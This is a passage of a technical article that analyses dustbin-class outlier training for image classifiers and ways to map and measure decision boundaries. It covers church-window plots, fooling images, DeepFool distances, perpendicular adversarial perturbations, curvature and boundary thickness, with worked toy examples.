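The comparison leaves out outlier exposure with real photographs, which Abrahao tested on CIFAR-10 using the highest probability as the score. On near-OOD images, VOS had an AUROC of 87.62%, slightly below the vanilla network and far below outlier exposure. That test did not include GCOS, so we don't know whether placing the outliers better can close the gap.

One version of GCOS also has a weakness, because it averages all the low-variance directions into one. PCA does not determine the sign of a direction, since a vector and its reverse describe the same component. Reversing some of the signs changes the average, so the direction of the outliers depends partly on the arbitrary signs that the software returns. The other version uses the directions separately and avoids this problem.

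### The cost on clean and shifted images

The outliers that helped most on CIFAR-10 also caused the most rejections of clean images. The network rejected 0.07% of clean test images when trained with house numbers in its dustbin class, 5.69% with CIFAR-100 outliers, and 8.74% with CIFAR-100 and blends together. House numbers are easy to separate from animals and vehicles. Rejecting photographs that resemble the known classes requires a boundary much closer to those classes, which puts some known images on the wrong side.

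Many of these rejections replace mistakes. When Abbasi and colleagues added the CIFAR-100 outliers, errors fell by 3.74 percentage points and accuracy by 1.95. If the other answers had stayed the same, about a third of the rejected images would be ones the vanilla network got right. Adding the blends increased rejections by another 3.05 points, but errors fell by only 1.12 and accuracy by 1.93, so nearly two thirds of the additional rejections replaced correct answers. Under Abbasi's penalty rule, adding blends helps on clean images only if the penalty $\delta$ for a rejection is below 0.37.

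Networks trained on outliers also reject some inputs from the classes they know, and how many depends on the task. On MNIST, the network with letters and blends in its dustbin rejected 0.08% of clean digits. In Abbasi's test on city sounds, a harder task, the network with the best outliers rejected 12.02% of known sounds, and its accuracy was 63.13%, compared with 67.27% for the vanilla network.

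Clean test images come from the same source as the training images, so they understate how much accuracy a network loses in use. Outlier exposure with the full TIN-597 set lowered the accuracy of Abrahao's network by about one percentage point on clean images, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a loss of more than 10% on shifted images. Abbasi and colleagues did not test their augmented CNNs on naturally shifted images of known classes. A dustbin network might reject such images instead of misclassifying them, which would still make it less useful.

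Detection scores can fail to reveal this drawback, and can even be higher because of it. In the coloured-digit test of GCOS, the OOD images are still digits from zero to nine, with only their colours changed. A network that ignored colour and classified every digit correctly would have no basis for detecting these images as OOD, so it would do badly on the test.

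## Cross-sections of input space

Rejection rates describe the network's behaviour only on images that somebody has collected or made. A map of input space shows the predicted class at every point in an area, including points with no test image. For photographs, such a map covers only a thin slice of the space, but if each input is just two numbers, it can cover the whole space around the data.

### The whole space on one page

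Abbasi and colleagues drew maps of this kind for their two crescents of points, between which the vanilla network divides the whole plane. They then trained a dustbin class on three different sets of outliers, using a small ReLU network with three layers:

- Outliers along the decision boundary put a dustbin region between the crescents, but the known classes keep most of the empty plane.
- A compact cluster beside one crescent also leaves most of the empty plane to the known classes.
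- Outliers spread all around both crescents take over much more of the empty plane.

We can quantify these differences with a simpler classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest training point. Suppose the two known classes have one training point each, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the map covers the square from −5 to 5 on both axes.

| Training outliers | Share of the square left to known classes | Distance from (1, 0) to the other known class |
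|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| One on the boundary, at (0, 0) | 90% | 1.5 |
| One beside a class, at (3, 0) | 70% | 1 |
| Six around both classes, at (±3, 0), (±1, 2) and (±1, −2) | 8% | 1 |
| All six and the one at (0, 0) | 6% | 1.5 |

The six surrounding outliers remove nearly all of the area wrongly assigned to a class, but an attacker who starts at (1, 0) can still reach the other class by moving only 1 unit. The outlier on the boundary removes little area but makes this attack harder. Abbasi and colleagues draw the same distinction from their maps.

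Real images occupy far fewer dimensions than the input space has. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) studies a simple case with one extra dimension. It places two circles of training points in a flat plane inside three-dimensional space, and maps the predicted class on parallel planes up to 5 units above and below the data. No training point constrains the network there, and the boundary it learns depends on the optimisation algorithm and the length of training. The maps average 20 retrainings, and faded colours mark where the networks disagree.

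### How to draw a church window

For photographs, Abbasi and colleagues used *church-window plots*, a method that they take from a 2016 book chapter by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow. The name refers to colourful stained glass, as *DeepAdversaries* (2021) explains. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an image $x$.
2. Run an attack on it and take the direction of the resulting change as $e_1$.
3. Draw a random vector $r$ and subtract the part that points along $e_1$, which leaves the perpendicular direction $e_2 = r - \frac{r\cdot e_1}{e_1\cdot e_1}\,e_1$.
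4. Build a grid of altered images, and colour each grid point by the class that the network predicts there:

$$c(a,b) = \arg\max_k \; z_k(x + a\,e_1 + b\,e_2), \qquad -\epsilon \le a, b \le \epsilon .$$

The original image is at the centre of the plot, where $a$ and $b$ are zero.

We can work through a small grid using the toy network of cats, dogs and trucks, with its features as the input. We add a third input value $h_3$, which doesn't affect the scores of the known classes, and a dustbin score of $3|h_3|$. The cat is at (2, 1, 0), and the attack direction towards "dog" is $e_1 = (-1, 1, 0)$. Two directions perpendicular to $e_1$ are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

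With $e_2 = (1, 1, 0)$, the point at $a = 0.8$ and $b = -1$ is (0.2, 0.8, 0). The scores for cat, dog, truck and dustbin are 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 0, so we colour this point "truck". The same calculation at the other grid points gives two 3×3 church windows:

| $e_2$ | $b$ | $a = -0.8$ | $a = 0$ | $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | cat | cat | dog |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | cat | cat | dog |
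| (1, 1, 0) | −1 | cat | cat | truck |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | dustbin | dustbin | dustbin |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | cat | cat | dog |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1 | dustbin | dustbin | dustbin |

Both windows show the same network, cat and attack, but one contains no dustbin region and the other is two-thirds dustbin. The two planes share only the line $b = 0$, which runs along the attack direction. The successful attack at $a = 0.8$ lies on this line, so the large dustbin areas above and below the line do not stop it.

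### The windows of the augmented CNN

Abbasi and colleagues drew church windows for several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with attack directions from the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. For each image and attack, they drew four windows with different random perpendicular directions. They give the range $\epsilon$ as 0.2 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. In the vanilla networks' windows, wrong classes occupy large areas near the original image. In the augmented networks' windows, dustbin regions fill or shrink many of these areas.

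This fits the rejection rates, and it also shows that the network rejects whole connected areas around some images, not just isolated adversarial examples. However, Abbasi computed the attack directions on a separate vanilla network, so the windows show only what the augmented network does along a transferred attack. The remaining fooling regions may lie in other directions. Looking for them would require running the attack on the augmented network itself and making it reach a wrong known class instead of the dustbin.

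The rejection tests also roughly indicate how typical the windows are. If the axes have the same units as the attack, a CIFAR-10 image altered with $\epsilon = 0.03$ lies on the horizontal axis at $a = 0.03$. The network trained with CIFAR-100 outliers misclassified about three in ten such images, so a similar share of windows for randomly chosen images should still show a fooling region at that point. A small set of plots with hardly any such regions would be a favourable selection.

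The size of the CIFAR-10 windows may also make the dustbin look more effective. They extend to 0.1, more than three times the strength of that attack, so the part within 0.03 of the image along both axes fills only 9% of the window. Abbasi's augmented networks rejected more fast-gradient-sign images as the noise increased, so we would expect a lot of dustbin near the window's edges even if the network often fails close to the image. On MNIST the range matches the attack strength of 0.2, so the whole window is relevant.

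### The plane decides the picture

The decision boundary around a single image can look curved, flat or very distant, depending on the plane plotted. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows all three for the same kind of deep network, and reports that the boundary appears far from the image in most planes spanned by two random directions.

Geometry alone can make a vulnerable network look very robust in a plot of a random plane through an image. If the decision boundary is perfectly flat and lies at distance $d$ from an image with $n$ pixel values, a random plane through the image is almost parallel to the boundary and typically meets it no closer than about $d\sqrt{n/2}$ from the image. For CIFAR-10, that is 39 times the true distance.

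A church window avoids this problem by using an attack direction as one axis. But if the boundary is flat and the attack points straight at it, the boundary is a vertical line in every window, whichever perpendicular direction is used as the other axis. Extra windows for the same image add information only where the boundary curves or another region begins. More usefully, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) draws several kinds of slice through the same CIFAR-10 test image, each chosen to illustrate a different aspect of the network's errors.

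*Multi-attacks* (2023) shows that optimisation can find a plane through input space on which the class regions spell words or form drawings, without changing the network's weights. The plane is $X_0 + \alpha P_x + \beta P_y$, where $X_0$ is an image and $P_x$ and $P_y$ are two changes optimised to produce the pattern. Input space evidently contains so many differently arranged regions that a search can find a plane with almost any pattern. A striking cross-section is therefore weak evidence unless we know how the researchers chose the plane.

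### Planes through three images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used planes that depend on neither an attack nor a random direction. Any three images that do not lie on one line define a plane. If $v_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and $v_2 = x_3 - x_1$, its points are

$$x = x_1 + s\,v_1 + t\left(v_2 - \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{v_1\cdot v_1}\,v_1\right) .$$

The second image is at $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, and the third is at $t = 1$. The bracket removes the part of $v_2$ that points along $v_1$, as in a church window. The points between the images are their blends, including the half-and-half mixtures that Abbasi and colleagues assigned to the dustbin class. These planes could therefore show whether training on such blends creates a rejected area between the known classes. The networks that Somepalli and colleagues tested had no dustbin class, so they divided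 the space between the images among the known classes.

The researchers also measured how often two networks predicted the same class. They drew 500 random triplets of training images and placed 2,500 points on the plane through each triplet. Two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their training run agreed on 83.74% of the points, two VGG networks on 80.92%, and two vision transformers on 75.13%. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions, while fully connected networks divided the planes into more, smaller regions.

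Abbasi's comparison lacks this baseline. Her vanilla and augmented networks come from separate training runs, and retraining a VGG network changes the predicted class on about 19% of such a plane even without outliers in the training data. Church windows stay much closer to a single image, so the percentage may differ there. A dustbin region can only come from training with a dustbin class, but a change from one wrong class to another may come from retraining alone. Training several networks of each kind and averaging each class's share over many planes could separate the effect of outlier training from that of retraining.

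### Planes through two adversarial directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction of a church window with one found by another attack. They searched for the shortest change that makes the network misclassify an image, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to it, and so on. A plane spanned by two of these directions shows where the boundary comes close to the image along both axes. In other plots, they pointed one axis at the most distant boundary point they had sampled among these directions, to show where the boundary moves away from the image.

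They state how they selected each plane, so readers know that some of these plots show extreme cases. They also shade the areas where pixel values leave the valid range. The church-window formula does not keep pixels within this range. For example, an MNIST digit has many black pixels with value 0, and moving away from the original in either direction will usually push some of them below 0. Parts of a window may therefore represent inputs that no image file can contain.

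None of the networks in the study had outlier training, though the same search would work on an augmented one.

### Why a slice keeps distances

Paiton and colleagues prefer slices to projections, such as the PCA plots of feature space, because a projection distorts distances. In a slice, every point on the page is exactly one input. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance between two inputs on the plane is

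$$\lVert (a-a')\,e_1 + (b-b')\,e_2\rVert = \sqrt{(a-a')^2 + (b-b')^2} ,$$

which is the distance on the page. A projection instead drops coordinates, and with them part of the distance. A projection onto the first two coordinates even puts (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) in the same place, and if the network assigns them to different classes, that place has no single correct colour. A decision boundary drawn on a projection can therefore be wrong even if every calculation behind it is right.

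Slices need a common scale on their axes to be compared directly. *DeepAdversaries* rescales each axis to run from −1 to 1 for each image, and warns that this makes plots of different images hard to compare. A region that looks twice as wide as a region in another plot may be narrower in input space.

A slice also has the drawback that hardly any real images lie exactly on its plane, so we cannot add a thousand test photographs to the map and see which regions they fall into. A projection, such as a PCA plot, can include all of them.

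### Area on a slice and volume in input space

The area of a region on a slice is a poor guide to its volume. Suppose a known class occupies a ball of radius 1, and the dustbin occupies the rest of a ball of radius 2 around it. On a slice through the centre, the known class fills a quarter of the disc, but in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it fills only $2^{-3072}$ of the larger ball, or about $10^{-925}$.

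Random sampling estimates volume better than cross-sections do. If every pixel value is uniformly random, each image is a random point in the box of valid images, so the fraction of images that get a label estimates the fraction of the box it covers. If 1,000 such images all got the same label, we could be 95% confident that it covers at least 99.7% of the box. In plots by Somepalli and colleagues, a convolutional network (DenseNet) labeled all the noise images "bird", while a vision transformer labeled them "frog" or "automobile". Their plots of planes through photographs with shuffled pixels were similarly uniform.

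The researchers attribute this uniformity to a general property of high-dimensional boxes. Suppose a network's output $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most $L/\sqrt n$ per unit of distance. For random noise, $f$ is then within $t$ of its median with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{L}{\pi t\sqrt n}\; e^{-\pi n t^2/L^2} .$$

(This exponent comes from the end of the proof. The main text has an extra factor of 2 that the proof does not support.) With $n = 3072$, $L = 5$ and $t = 0.1$, the probability is at least 99.4%. But $L = 5$ means that the output changes by at most 0.09 per unit of distance everywhere in the box. If an adversarial change of length 0.5 lowers the confidence from 1 to 0.5, $L$ must be at least 55, and the formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. The lemma therefore doesn't explain the uniform regions of a network that small changes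 can fool, although the plots still show that the regions exist.

Rejected volume can be a misleading goal for outlier training, because a network can reject all random noise, which makes up almost the entire input box, without rejecting unfamiliar photographs.

Church windows are also limited because each shows only one random direction, $e_2$, perpendicular to the attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 independent perpendicular directions, and $e_2$ is a random mixture of them. If a fooling region lies along one particular perpendicular direction, $e_2$ typically has a component of only about 0.018 along it, so a step of length 1 along $e_2$ moves the image 0.018 towards the region. Windows drawn with four different random directions can easily look alike and all miss the region.

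### Fooling images

Researchers can also search directly, without mapping a cross-section, for an input that is far from any real image but that the network classifies with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune did this with an evolutionary algorithm in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that has received the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly picks one of these images and makes a randomly changed copy. If the copy receives higher confidence for any class than that class's current image, it replaces that image.

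"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" describes two ways of making images. One changes individual pixels, starting from random noise. The other evolves a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. On MNIST, both quickly produced images that people could not recognise as digits but that LeNet, an early convolutional network, classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

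AlexNet, a larger network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool with noise. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the classes was 21.59%, and 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. Many contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Removing repeated copies of a feature often lowered the confidence slightly, so the network seems to have added up evidence from local features whether or not they formed a plausible object.

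Nguyen and colleagues explain the result with a diagram in which each class's region extends far beyond its training images, and fooling images lie deep inside it. The experiments show that such high-confidence areas exist, but not how much of input space they fill. On ImageNet, the search from noise progressed slowly, which suggests that these areas are rare among random images. The diagram's distances are also schematic, since the researchers judged the images by their appearance and the network's confidence, not by measured distance.

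These percentages describe networks from 2014 or earlier and should not be applied to current ones. Even then, many fooling images were partly specific to one network. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave the same label as AlexNet to only 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Showing the old images to a newer network would therefore be a weak test, because a new search might still find images that fool it. Hein and colleagues used brightened noise to show that later networks could be highly confident far from real photographs. The noise plots of Somepalli and colleagues, which include a vision transformer, show which labels the networks chose, but not whether they were confident.

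In an early test of a dustbin class, also in the 2014 study, Nguyen and colleagues added patterned fooling images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network, and ran the evolution again. On MNIST, evolution still produced new fooling images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds, when such images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

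The retrained ImageNet network had partly learned to recognise how the images were made. When given 70 images from a website where people use the same kind of pattern generator to evolve recognisable pictures, it put 45 in the fooling class. That class therefore covered a region of computer-made patterns, including some that people can recognise.

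## Measuring decision boundaries in many dimensions

A church window plot shows two of the 3,072 dimensions around a CIFAR-10 image. To describe more of them, researchers measure how far the decision boundary is from the image, in how many directions it is close, how much it curves, and how quickly the network's confidence changes near it.

### Distance to the nearest boundary

If the sign of a linear score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ decides between two classes, DeepFool's distance rule becomes $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$, and the shortest change that reaches the boundary is

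$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

The shortest step to the boundary points along $w$ because the score changes fastest in that direction. With a score of 2 and a weight vector of length 10, the boundary is $2/10 = 0.2$ away. If we instead measure a step by its largest change to any pixel value, we divide the score by the sum of the absolute weights rather than by $\lVert w\rVert$. With 3,072 equally large weights, an attacker can cover the same distance of 0.2 by changing every pixel value by only 0.0036.

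For a deep network, DeepFool repeats this step with the gradient at the current point in place of $w$:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla f(x_i)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x_i) .$$

DeepFool may not stop at the nearest point of the boundary. Suppose the boundary is the ellipse $f(x,y) = x^2 + 4y^2 - 4 = 0$ and the input is at (1, 0.5). The score there is −2 and the gradient is (2, 4), so DeepFool moves to (1.2, 0.9), which is outside the ellipse, so it stops there. The step is 0.45 long, but the nearest point on the ellipse is only 0.35 away.

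Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and a poor attack gives a loose bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each change by the length of the image and averaged over test images. With the DeepFool attack, the average relative distance was 0.27% for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, both ImageNet networks. The fast gradient sign method gave 3.5% and 4.7%, which are more than ten times as large and rank the two networks in the opposite order.

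### Why random directions mislead

Searching for the boundary by adding random noise to an image greatly overstates the distance, for the same reason that the random axis of a church window tends to miss a fooling region. A random step typically moves a CIFAR-10 image towards the boundary by only $1/\sqrt{3072} = 0.018$ of the step's length, so it has to be about 11 units long to reach a flat boundary 0.2 away. But half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never meet it, and only about one in six meets it within 11 units.

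Searching a random subspace finds smaller changes that cross the boundary than searching along a single random direction. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that projecting the gradient onto a random subspace with $k$ of the $n$ dimensions typically keeps a fraction $\sqrt{k/n}$ of its length. An attacker who can freely combine 50 random directions can therefore cross the same flat boundary with a change of about 1.6 units, and one with 768 directions needs about 0.4. No change within a subspace perpendicular to the gradient brings the image closer to a flat boundary.

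In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance from MNIST digits to a trained network's decision boundary in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test digit of another class, and towards a random image that the network assigns to another class. The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and furthest in the random one.

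### Counting the directions that cross

An image might have one adversarial direction or hundreds. Tramèr and colleagues look for directions that are perpendicular to each other, so that they don't count near-copies of the same one. They prove a lemma that gives an upper bound on the number of these directions if the decision boundary is flat.

Let the boundary lie at distance $d$, with $u$ the unit vector that points straight at it. Suppose that $m$ perpendicular steps of equal length $D$, along unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_m$, all cross the boundary. A step along $e_i$ moves the image $D(u\cdot e_i)$ towards the boundary, so $u\cdot e_i$ must be at least $d/D$. The squares of a unit vector's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, which gives

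$$1 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}(u\cdot e_i)^2 \;\ge\; m\,\frac{d^2}{D^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \ge d\sqrt m .$$

In the toy network, the typical cat at (2, 1) lies 0.71 from the tie with dog. Lowering the first feature by 1 reaches the tie, and so does raising the second by 1. These two steps are perpendicular, and each is $\sqrt2$ times as long as the shortest path to the tie. If a flat boundary is 0.2 away, an attacker can reach it in up to 25 perpendicular directions with steps of length 1, and in up to 100 with steps of length 2. Reaching it in all 3,072 directions takes steps about 11 units long, which is about as long as random noise must be to reach it.

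Finding many adversarial directions therefore doesn't show that a boundary is complicated. A single flat boundary has many of them if the attacker may make a change several times longer than the shortest one that crosses it. A similar rule holds when the limit applies to each pixel value separately. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) constructs $k$ perpendicular patterns that raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount. On a linear score with equally large weights, each pattern has $1/\sqrt k$ of the effect of the fast gradient sign pattern. With 25 patterns, each has to match the gradient's sign on only 60% of the pixel values.

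Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which a change of length 5 fooled a fully connected MNIST network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. They found 15 on a convolutional network. They also drew random mixtures of these changes, scaled to the same length, and 99% fooled the fully connected network. A flat boundary would produce this result if the mixtures add the changes without reversing any, since every such mixture moves at least as far towards the boundary as the individual changes do.

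The average of 44 is harder to explain. In a related experiment, the boundary of an MNIST network was on average 1.64 from the digits in the adversarial direction. If the boundary were flat and exactly 1.64 from every digit, changes of length 5 could cross it in at most nine perpendicular directions. Variation in this distance could explain some of the gap, because a digit only 0.35 from the boundary allows 204 directions and raises the average considerably. The two experiments also used slightly different networks.

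Paiton and colleagues also object that Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered digits to the valid pixel range, which changes the directions of the alterations. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 digits, no two clipped alterations were exactly perpendicular. Exact perpendicularity is a strict standard, but clipping can matter a lot on MNIST, where most pixels are black and cannot get any darker.

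### Fifty perpendicular perturbations

Paiton and colleagues avoid clipping by building the pixel limits into the search. Having found perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{m-1}$ for an image $x$, they look for the next one by solving

$$\min_{\delta_m}\; \frac{1}{L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\lVert\delta_m\rVert$$

under three conditions: some wrong class must outscore the correct one, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and $\delta_m$ must be perpendicular to all the earlier perturbations. The left-hand term is small when the network's loss on the correct class is large, so it favours misclassification. The other term favours short changes, and a binary search sets its weight $\kappa$. The result is again an upper bound, because the optimiser may miss a shorter change.

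They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. For every image it found 50 perpendicular perturbations, at which point they stopped it. They compared vanilla networks with adversarially trained ones, which had learned from images altered by up to 0.5 units. The next table gives the number of images, out of 100, whose first or tenth perturbation was longer than a given length. (Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, and dividing these by the accuracy on clean images gives the counts.)

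| Length | Vanilla, first | Vanilla, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the vanilla network, nearly every image had a boundary within 0.25 units, a typical change of about one brightness level out of 256 in each pixel value. The tenth perturbation was usually still within that distance. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away but lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%.

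Paiton and colleagues then drew 100 random directions in the subspace spanned by the first $m$ perturbations and located the boundary along each one by binary search. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as $m$ rose, mostly in the first few dimensions. The pattern was similar for a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet, and how a network was trained mattered more than its architecture. The researchers conclude that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large, continuous subspaces, and that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets.

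### What a flat boundary would predict

If the boundary were a single flat surface and the search were exact, the first perturbation would point straight at it. All later ones would have to be perpendicular to the first, so they could never cross the boundary. With ten classes, the correct class has at most nine neighbours. Nine flat boundaries would allow at most nine perpendicular perturbations, but the search found 50 for every image.

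Tramèr's bound allows for an inexact search, since it doesn't assume that any step points straight at the boundary. In 89 of the 100 images, the vanilla network's tenth perturbation was no longer than 0.25. If the first nine were no longer than the tenth, a single flat boundary would have to lie within $0.25/\sqrt{10} = 0.079$ of these images. Yet in at least 43 of them, the first perturbation was longer than 0.1. Since a nearly flat boundary is the easiest kind to search, the boundary probably bends, or several boundaries lie close together.

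Very little bending is enough. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius $R$ around the image, off centre so that its nearest point is at distance $d$. A step perpendicular to the direction of that point meets the circle after

$$s = \sqrt{2Rd - d^2} .$$

For $d = 0.2$ and a radius of 10, the circle looks almost flat near the image, but the perpendicular step still meets it after 2 units. With a radius of 0.5, the step meets it after only 0.4 units.

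The slow growth of the sampled distances is weaker evidence that the boundary bends than the perturbations themselves are. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance $d$, and an $m$-dimensional subspace contains the direction perpendicular to it. A random direction in that subspace typically meets the boundary after about $d\sqrt m$, if at all. The distance to a flat boundary therefore also grows slowly, and mostly in the first few dimensions.

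The share of random directions that meet a nearby boundary would distinguish the two cases, because a flat boundary can be met in at most half of them. The published data do not settle this. Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which left at least 40% of the directions in the vanilla network and at least 60% in the adversarially trained one. Some of the omitted points may be far away. Others may be close to an image with many pure black or white pixels, where almost any direction pushes a pixel out of range. This problem is extreme for MNIST digits, and for more than 95% of them the search found fewer than 30 perpendicular perturbations.

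### Curvature

Paiton and colleagues also measured the bending of the decision boundary directly. At a point on a surface, the curvature in a given direction is $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in that direction. The *principal curvatures* are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions that include those of strongest bending. In a 3,072-dimensional image space, a decision boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at every point.

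Computing the curvature of a decision boundary requires second derivatives of the difference between two class scores. A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives because its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The researchers therefore trained networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and measured the curvature for 50 test images, with ten adversarial directions each.

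Decision boundaries curved more near adversarial examples than where they were crossed on the way from one test image to another. The curvature was also much stronger within the subspace of adversarial perturbations than within random subspaces, so a test in random subspaces would have missed most of it. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, especially close to the images. The adversarially trained networks' boundaries were also farther from the images, which doesn't follow from their being flatter.

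For vanilla networks, the average curvature of the boundary near images was negative. This is puzzling because positive curvature, in the paper's convention, means that the boundary bends round towards the image, as in the circle above, which brings it within reach of perpendicular steps. Every boundary point also had positive curvature in some directions, and the search may have picked out those directions. A perpendicular step also meets the boundary somewhere other than the nearest point, possibly with a different class on the other side, so the curvature at the nearest point need not predict where the step crosses.

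The researchers argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and tested them on spheres of radius $r$, where every principal curvature should be $1/r$. For one formula, published by Poole and colleagues in 2016, the average error was 5 for a circle of radius 0.1 and 1 for a ten-dimensional sphere of the same radius. These are exactly the errors we would get if the formula returned all the correct curvatures plus one extra zero, for the direction that leads off the surface. Measurements made with it may be fine once the zero is dropped. An extra zero does not explain the errors of another earlier formula, which missed the correct values by factors of up to a million.

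### Boundary thickness

Distance and curvature describe where the labels change. *Boundary thickness*, which Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, introduced, describes how gradually the probabilities change on the way. Take two inputs $x_r$ and $x_s$ that the network assigns to classes $i$ and $j$. Let $g_{ij}$ be the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$, and let $x(t)$ run along the straight line between the two inputs. The thickness is

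$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_r - x_s\rVert \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right] ,$$

the average length of the stretch on which the lead of class $i$ is between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the experiments, $x_r$ was a training image, $x_s$ an adversarial example made from it, $\alpha$ was 0 and $\beta$ was 0.75. This measures the stretch from the boundary back to the point where the image's own class leads by 0.75. If $\beta$ is 1 and $x_s$ is the nearest boundary point, the thickness of that stretch is simply the distance to the boundary.

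For a linear classifier with two classes, the thickness with these settings is $1.95/\lVert w\rVert$. Doubling all the weights and the bias halves the thickness without moving the boundary or changing any label. Similarly, dividing the scores by a constant greater than 1 increases it. Thickness is therefore informative about networks whose confidence comes from training, but it would be a poor target to optimize because rescaling the scores can increase it.

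Yang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways. Boundaries were thickest after *mixup*, which trains on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion, and thinnest after training without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The networks with thicker boundaries were also more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries were more robust, while the average distance to the boundary did not distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones. The researchers could only approximate that distance along the direction of an attack, so the comparison may understate how well distance tracks robustness.

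They also measured a network trained with *noisy mixup*, which adds a class similar to a dustbin class. This eleventh class, "NONE", is for images of pure noise, which the method blends with photographs during training. An image that is 70% cat and 30% noise has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "NONE", whereas Abbasi and colleagues assigned their blends entirely to the dustbin class. Noisy mixup gave thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.0% to 94.4%.

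However, an extra class can increase thickness without moving the boundary between the known classes. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05 at some point. The lead is 0.90, which is too large for the point to count towards the thickness. If an extra class takes half of each probability, the lead falls to 0.45 and the point counts, even though "cat" is still 19 times as probable as "dog". To test whether outlier training makes the known classes harder to confuse, we need to measure where a wrong known class becomes more probable than the correct one.

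### Classes met along attack directions

Abbasi and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They computed attacks directly on the augmented CNNs, which had been trained with letters or CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers, and moved MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images in the resulting directions. The images reached the dustbin more often than a fooling class, meaning a known class other than the correct one.

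As a control, they moved each image up to halfway towards its nearest neighbour of the same class. Along these "legitimate" directions, the augmented networks mostly kept the correct label, so the dustbin region does not closely surround every image on all sides.

Abbasi and colleagues infer that white-box attacks become harder, because an attacker has to get past the dustbin to reach a wrong class, which may take more steps or a larger change. The counts make this plausible but do not establish it. They omit the order in which the classes appear and the distance to each, so a direction that leads from "cat" to "dog" and then to the dustbin may count the same as one that reaches the dustbin first. The fast gradient sign direction also raises the loss for the correct class regardless of which class replaces it. An attacker who wants a wrong label would instead choose a direction that avoids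 the dustbin, and the counts include no such directions.

### Two distances for a dustbin network

For a vanilla network, the distance to the nearest boundary is the shortest change that causes an error. In a dustbin network the nearest boundary may lead to a rejection instead, so we need two distances for each image:

$$d_{\text{rej}} = \min\{\lVert r\rVert : \text{the dustbin wins at } x+r\}, \qquad d_{\text{err}} = \min\{\lVert r\rVert : \text{a wrong known class wins at } x+r\} .$$

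We can compute both for the typical cat at (2, 1, 0) in the toy network with three inputs $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, using the dustbin score from the church windows, $3\lvert h_3\rvert$, and a new one:

| Dustbin score | Distance to rejection | Distance to a wrong known class |
|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | – | 0.71 |
| $(h_1+h_2)/2 + 0.25$ | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| $3\lvert h_3\rvert$ | 0.63 | 0.71 |

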